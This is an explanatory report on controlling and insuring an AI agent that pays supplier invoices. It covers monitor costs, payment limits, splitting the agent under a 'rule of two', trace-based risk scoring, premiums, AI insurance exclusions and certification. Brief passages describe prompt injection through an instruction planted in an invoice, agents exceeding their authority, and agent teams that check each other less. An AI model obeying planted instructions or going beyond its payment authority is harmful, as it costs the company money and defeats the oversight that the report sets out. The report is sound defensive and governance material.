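|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 228 | $3,400 | $164,600 |
| 1% | 1,307 | $19,600 | $148,400 |
| 5% | 6,102 | $91,500 | $76,500 |
| 9.3% | 11,200 | $168,000 | Nothing |
| 66.7% | 80,068 | $1.2 million | A loss of about $1 million |

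The last row uses the false-positive rate that Zavrak cites from an earlier study. A company would do better to switch off a monitor with that rate.

Reviewing every payment would be worse still, costing $1.8 million a year to prevent at most $240,000 of losses. The average payment has a one in 20,000 chance of causing a loss, so a $15 review pays off only if the loss would be more than $300,000. Requiring approval for every payment above $10,000 may still be right, because fraudsters presumably prefer large sums. A $10,000 payment justifies a $15 review if its chance of causing a loss is at least 0.15%, or thirty times the average. The company can check its past bad sessions to see whether large payments are that much riskier.

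The cost of a review matters as much as the false-positive rate. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* assumes that compliance staff would review financial work, at $220 per review. At that price the 1,307 reviews would cost about $288,000, more than they save, and the company would need a false-positive rate near 0.5% to break even. The $15 figure is probably too low, since it leaves out the cost of paying honest suppliers late. Reviewers also make mistakes, particularly when 11 of every 12 alerts are false. If they recognised only 80% of bad payments, the saving before costs would fall to about $134,000.

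### Limits on what the agent can do

Reviewers have to pick out the bad payments, but a limit works even if nobody notices anything wrong. The company's approval rule stops the agent from sending more than $10,000 at a time on its own. This does not cap the damage, because the agent can make many payments. The most it can send is

limit per payment × payments an hour × hours until someone stops it

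The agent normally makes about 14 payments an hour, but a session takes only 12.9 seconds, so a single copy could make 279 payments, worth $2.8 million, in the first hour. A limit of 20 payments an hour would reduce this to $200,000. The company could also pay no more than $50,000 a day to accounts added in the past week, which would delay few honest suppliers because they rarely change banks.

Limits reduce the average loss too. If they could cap every loss at $100,000, the expected annual loss would fall from $240,000 to about $143,000. The real reduction would be smaller, because a payment limit doesn't cap lawyers' fees or the losses from a stolen supplier list.

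The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) proposed several such measures to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* suggests tracking the number and type of financial actions an agent can start, the maximum value and speed of its transactions, the outside parties it can reach, and the time needed to detect and reverse a mistake. A company can work these out from the agent's permissions and a few drills, without waiting for a loss.

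Some combinations of permissions are dangerous whatever the amount involved. Trout and colleagues describe a "rule of two", under which an agent should do at most two of the following: process untrusted input, read non-public data, and communicate externally or make important changes. The payments agent does all three. The company could split it into two agents. One would read the emails and extract the invoice number and amount, with no access to bank details or the payment service. The other would never see an email and could pay only accounts in the supplier database. An instruction planted in an invoice would then reach only the agent that cannot pay. A false amount could still get through, so the gateway should compare each amount with the purchase order. The company should also test the two agents together, since Srinivasan and colleagues found that agents in teams tend to check less.

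### Scoring a session by what it puts at risk

The review rule above assigns every bad session the same average cost. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* instead estimates from the trace how much each session puts at risk. Its method, trace-economic underwriting, uses that estimate to decide when to call in a reviewer and to set an insurance premium. It covers only agents with a defined role and fixed permissions, because an insurer needs comparable past sessions to learn from.

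A program first sorts each tool call into a class, such as read, write, delete or financial. It then gives the action five scores.

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Irreversibility (I) | How hard the action is to undo, from 0 to 1 |
| Blast radius (B) | How many files, records or outside parties it affects |
| Uncertainty (U) | How much the model's choice varies when asked repeatedly |
| Timing (T) | When in the session it happens |
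| Attribution (A) | How well the logs would prove that the agent caused a loss |

The action's risk is

r = I × (w₁ × s(B) + w₂ × U + w₃ × T + w₄ × A)

where s(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and the weights w add up to 1. Because irreversibility multiplies everything else, an action that anyone can undo scores zero however much it affects. Reading a file scores 0 for irreversibility, editing a file with saved earlier versions 0.10, sending an email 0.80, making a payment 0.90 and deleting something permanently 1.

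This is a sensible way to rank damage, but it has some odd results. Reading a password file scores zero, even though a password can't be made secret again once it has leaked. Better logs also raise the score, and attribution has half the total weight in financial work. An insurer might want this because it pays only for losses the customer can prove, but a company deciding which payments to review should leave attribution out. The paper is also inconsistent about timing, because its formula raises the score as the session goes on while its scoring guide gives earlier actions more weight.

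The session's risk combines the average action with the worst ones:

R = 0.6 × average r + 0.4 × average r of the worst fifth

chance of failure = s(6R − 3)

In the paper's worked example, an agent repairs some date-handling code and then runs a migration that overwrites records in a live database. Eight of its ten actions score zero and the code edit scores 0.081. The migration scores

0.90 × (0.35 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.90) = 0.621

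and raises the estimated chance of failure from 6% to 23%. The proposed rule raises an alert when this chance is above 15% and the current action's irreversibility is above 0.5, so the agent would pause before the migration and not at some harmless read afterwards.

However, the example raises an alert only because it treats the single worst of nine actions as the worst fifth. A fifth of nine is nearly two, and averaging the worst two actions would give a 13% chance of failure and no alert. A company that adopts the method should first test its thresholds on its own sessions.

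#### From a score to a premium

An insurer rarely pays the whole of a loss. The expected claim for a session is

claim = p × v × (1 − k) × average of min(max(S − D, 0), C)

where p is the chance of a loss, S its size, D the deductible that the customer pays first, C the most the insurer will pay, k the share the customer keeps, and v a discount for losses that are hard to attribute. Take a $40,000 loss with a $5,000 deductible, a 20% share for the customer and a v of 0.9. The insurer would pay 0.9 × 0.8 × $35,000 = $25,200 on average, and the payments company would bear the other $14,800.

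The premium is then

premium = (1 + θ) × expected claim + λ × tail loss + administration

Tail loss, also called CVaR, is the average loss in the worst cases, here the worst 5%. The insurer charges for tail loss because it has to hold money for bad years. In the migration example, the expected loss is $6,453 and the tail loss is $18,327. With θ at 0.05, λ at 0.3 and $50 for administration, the premium for one ten-step session is $12,324, nearly twice the expected loss. The paper puts an engineer's review of such work at $80, so review would be a better buy than insurance even if it prevented only 2% of the loss.

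By the same formula, reviews could lower the payments company's insurance premium. With the loss distribution from the previous section, its tail loss is roughly $1.3 million a year, and full cover with no deductible or limit would cost about $640,000. The monitor and reviews would reduce the tail loss to about $630,000 and the premium to about $260,000. A real insurer might charge less for the tail because it spreads its risk over many customers. The calculation assumes that the monitor catches large losses as often as small ones.

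### What the simulation found

The researchers applied their method to 1,000 real sessions of coding agents, giving each an imaginary customer with assets to lose.

| Policy | Sessions reviewed | Tail loss |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate pricing alone | None | About $11,000 |
| Review every deletion, database action and financial action | 25.7% | $5,018 |
| Review when the expected saving exceeds the cost | 18.8% | $3,069 |
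| Follow a panel of AI reviewers | 51.3% | About $3,100 |

Choosing what to review by expected saving cut the tail loss by 72% and matched the AI panel with far fewer reviews. Pricing alone did not change the tail loss, because a premium only determines who pays for it. A high premium might make a real customer more careful, but this comparison does not include that effect. In a separate simulated portfolio, using the trace cut the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569 a session.

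The dollar figures are all simulated, and only 41 of the 1,000 sessions belonged to a financial customer. An expert accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, which supports the way the program sorts actions but provides little evidence of how much those actions would cost. The comparison also favours the method, because the method chose sessions to review using the same loss estimates that the researchers then used to score it, while the AI panel did not have those estimates.

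The score is also a weak predictor of failure. On 5,000 coding sessions it had an AUROC of 0.637, where guessing scores 0.5. A simple model that looked only at which tools the agent used reached 0.658. The paper attributes the 0.637 to adjusting two numbers in the formula that turns R into a chance of failure, but it reports only 0.548 for R itself. Adjusting those numbers can't change the order of the sessions except by reversing it, so the model that scored 0.637 must have used more information than the description suggests.

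For these reasons a company should not use the method to calculate what a session will cost. It seems more useful for deciding what to review first. In tests on artificial sessions, removing the irreversibility score harmed the ranking far more than removing any other, and using only irreversibility and blast radius worked nearly as well as using all five scores. The payments company could get much of the benefit by asking whether it can undo an action and how much the action could affect.

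In the study, premiums without a charge for tail loss covered claims and costs in fewer than 5% of simulated years. With λ at 1, they did so in about 80%, but fewer customers would buy at that price. Adding customers does not solve this if they use the same model. If a faulty update has a 1% chance each year of hitting all of them at once, an insurer without enough money to cover the losses has about a 1% chance of ruin each year, however many customers it has.

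### What insurers cover in late 2026

Most insurance coverage for AI agents is still unintentional. Trout and colleagues say that in March 2026 over 90% of insurers' exposure to agent risk was in policies that don't mention AI. Insurers call this silent coverage. They have not charged for the risk, and customers can't be sure their claims will be paid.

American insurers have begun to exclude AI from general liability policies, which cover injury to other people and damage to their property. In January the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that the broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. The exclusion defines generative AI as any machine-learning system that is trained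 on data and can create content or responses. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes two narrower versions, one for personal and advertising injury and one for products and completed work, and reports that more insurers are asking state regulators for permission to use all three. According to Trout and colleagues, regulators have approved over 80% of such forms.

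Lyons expects disputes over how far the exclusions reach, and "arising out of" could be read broadly. If an agent books the wrong electrician and the wiring later injures someone, the insurer could argue that the injury arose out of AI. The exclusions probably matter less for supplier payments, because sending money to the wrong account usually causes no injury or property damage.

Cyber insurance is closer to what the payments company needs. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that cyber insurers are mostly clarifying how their policies apply to AI, not excluding it. But most of these policies require a security event, such as unauthorised access. The fraud with the stolen logins would probably qualify, but a duplicate payment might not, because the agent used access that the company had deliberately given it. Some insurers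 may also decide that a costly choice by an agent working as designed is not a cyber event. This gap in cover could be large, since most of the harmful incidents in Wang, Alam and colleagues' study had no attacker.

Insurers also sell explicit AI cover, either as an addition to an existing policy, often with a low limit, or as a separate policy. Trout and colleagues put the highest limits at $50 million. The cover may not include the risk the buyer has in mind. For example, *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage* (McGee, 2026) reports that the insurer CFC has added AI to its intellectual property policy, which would not cover a misdirected payment.

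It is unclear whether insurance cover for AI is growing or shrinking overall. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) quotes Erin Kenneally, who argues that insurers are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding cover for it. Her company sells underwriters evidence for pricing AI, so she has a commercial interest in the problem. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are adding explicit AI cover across their main commercial policies, while American insurers are concentrating on exclusions.

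According to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026), the start-up Harbor has raised $10 million and plans to monitor all of a client's agents, block bad calls and cover the remaining risk with its own money. Covering that risk gives Harbor a strong reason to build a good monitor. But $10 million would not pay for many large claims, so a customer should ask who else would pay claims under the policy.

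The payments company should read the exclusions in any agent policy closely. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* proposes excluding prompt injection unless the customer has carried out specified input checks, and reassessing the policy after a major model upgrade. Trout and colleagues recommend excluding failures of the underlying model, because a few providers supply nearly everyone. Insurers have good reasons for these terms, but a policy that includes them might not pay for a planted invoice or a faulty model update, which are two of the most likely causes of a year of very large losses. Before signing, the company could describe each case to the insurer and ask for written confirmation of whether the policy covers it.

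It also makes sense to insure only losses that the company could not comfortably pay itself, because premiums cost more than insurers pay out in claims on average. With reviews in place, a policy that paid only the part of each loss above $100,000 would have expected claims of about $29,000 a year. The company can compare quotes with that figure.

### Standards and the records insurers want

An insurer needs some evidence that an agent is well run, and a certificate is quicker to check than the agent. Trout and colleagues compare four standards and frameworks.

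| Standard | Certification | Agent must reach set test scores | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 42001 | Yes | No | Every several years |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | No | No | Every several years |
| STAR for AI, from the Cloud Security Alliance | Yes | No | Unknown |
| AIUC-1 | Yes | Yes, with tests every quarter | Quarterly |

Three of the report's authors, including the lead author, work for AIUC, which maintains AIUC-1. They disclose this and also describe AIUC-1 as rigid, burdensome and something of a moving target. Still, frequent tests seem right for agents, because a certificate based on last year's model may not apply to this year's.

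AIUC's response to the Financial Stability Board describes how AIUC-1 would apply to an agent that might issue an unauthorised refund. The company being assessed shows the assessor which tools the agent may use, its rate or transaction limits and its records of tool calls. The company can also require human approval for sensitive actions. An independent tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority. A separate control, reproduced on myctrl.tools, requires logs of inputs, processing steps and outputs, with a check every 12 months.

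Certification can also come with insurance. *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026) reports that Lovable is the first coding-agent platform certified under AIUC-1, and that underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, provide the cover. A certifier with money at stake has a reason to be strict, but it also earns more by certifying more customers. Nobody seems to have published evidence yet that certified agents cause fewer losses.

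A certificate does not set the price. Trout and colleagues suggest starting from severity × probability × usage, then adjusting for the system, the sector and the chance of many customers claiming at once. Attempts to break the agent help to estimate severity, tests under normal conditions help to estimate probability, and telemetry measures usage. They would like insurers to get the following from model and cloud providers:

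- which model versions the agent uses, and whether its content filters are on
- which tools it calls, how often and in what order
- how often it takes high-impact actions, such as payments
- how often the provider blocks its requests
- whether the points where a person should approve an action work as intended

This is more a wish list than a current requirement. Trout and colleagues expect insurers to rely on frequent audits first and arrange these data feeds later. The payments company could supply most of the list from its own traces and gateway logs without sharing any invoice text.

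An insurer may also need the text to assess a claim. If a policy excludes failures of the underlying model, the insurer has to work out whether the model or the company's setup caused the loss, perhaps by running the same prompt on the model alone. If the company told its insurer that a person approves every payment above $10,000 and the logs include larger payments that nobody approved, the insurer has grounds to refuse the claim. AIUC recommends basing such investigations on records of what the agent did and treating the agent's written reasoning as an unverified explanation.

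### What the board needs to see

Directors have to decide how much loss the company will accept, how much authority the agent should have and whether to buy insurance. They can't read 1,307 alerts and don't need to for these decisions. AIUC suggests giving boards, auditors and engineers different levels of detail from the same evidence. For high-risk uses, it also wants a written conclusion that names the exact system, its limits, the remaining risks, the person accountable and the changes that would require a new assessment.

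For the payments agent, the main figures could fit on one page:

| Item | Figure | What it would prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Bad sessions a year | About 120, plausibly 111 to 174 | An investigation if one month has more than 15 |
| Expected annual loss | $240,000 without reviews, $72,000 with them | A decision on the $19,600 for reviews |
| Yearly chance of a loss above $1 million, with reviews | 0.5% or 1.9%, depending on an assumption about rare losses | A decision on limits and insurance |
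| Most the agent can send in an hour | $200,000 | Board approval for any increase |
| Main losses without cover | Duplicate payments; possibly prompt injection | Written answers from the insurer |

Suppose the board will accept no more than a 1% yearly chance of losing over $1 million at once. The agent meets this standard under the lower figure in the third row but not under the higher one, and the company doesn't have enough data to choose between them. Reporting only the 0.5% would hide this uncertainty from the board. It would be better to tighten the payment limits, because they restrict how much money the agent can send regardless of the assumption behind the figures.

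The gateway then has to enforce the board's decisions. If the board approves a limit of $200,000 an hour, an engineer should set that number in the gateway's rules, and the head of accounts payable should be able to lower it but not raise it. The company should also test the limit by trying to exceed it with a dummy payment service.

A quarterly report can be out of date within days. AIUC lists events that should trigger a new assessment, including a different model version, a new tool, a higher transaction limit and a serious near miss. If an agent is due to gain the ability to edit suppliers' bank details in the second week of a quarter, the board should hear about it before the change goes live.
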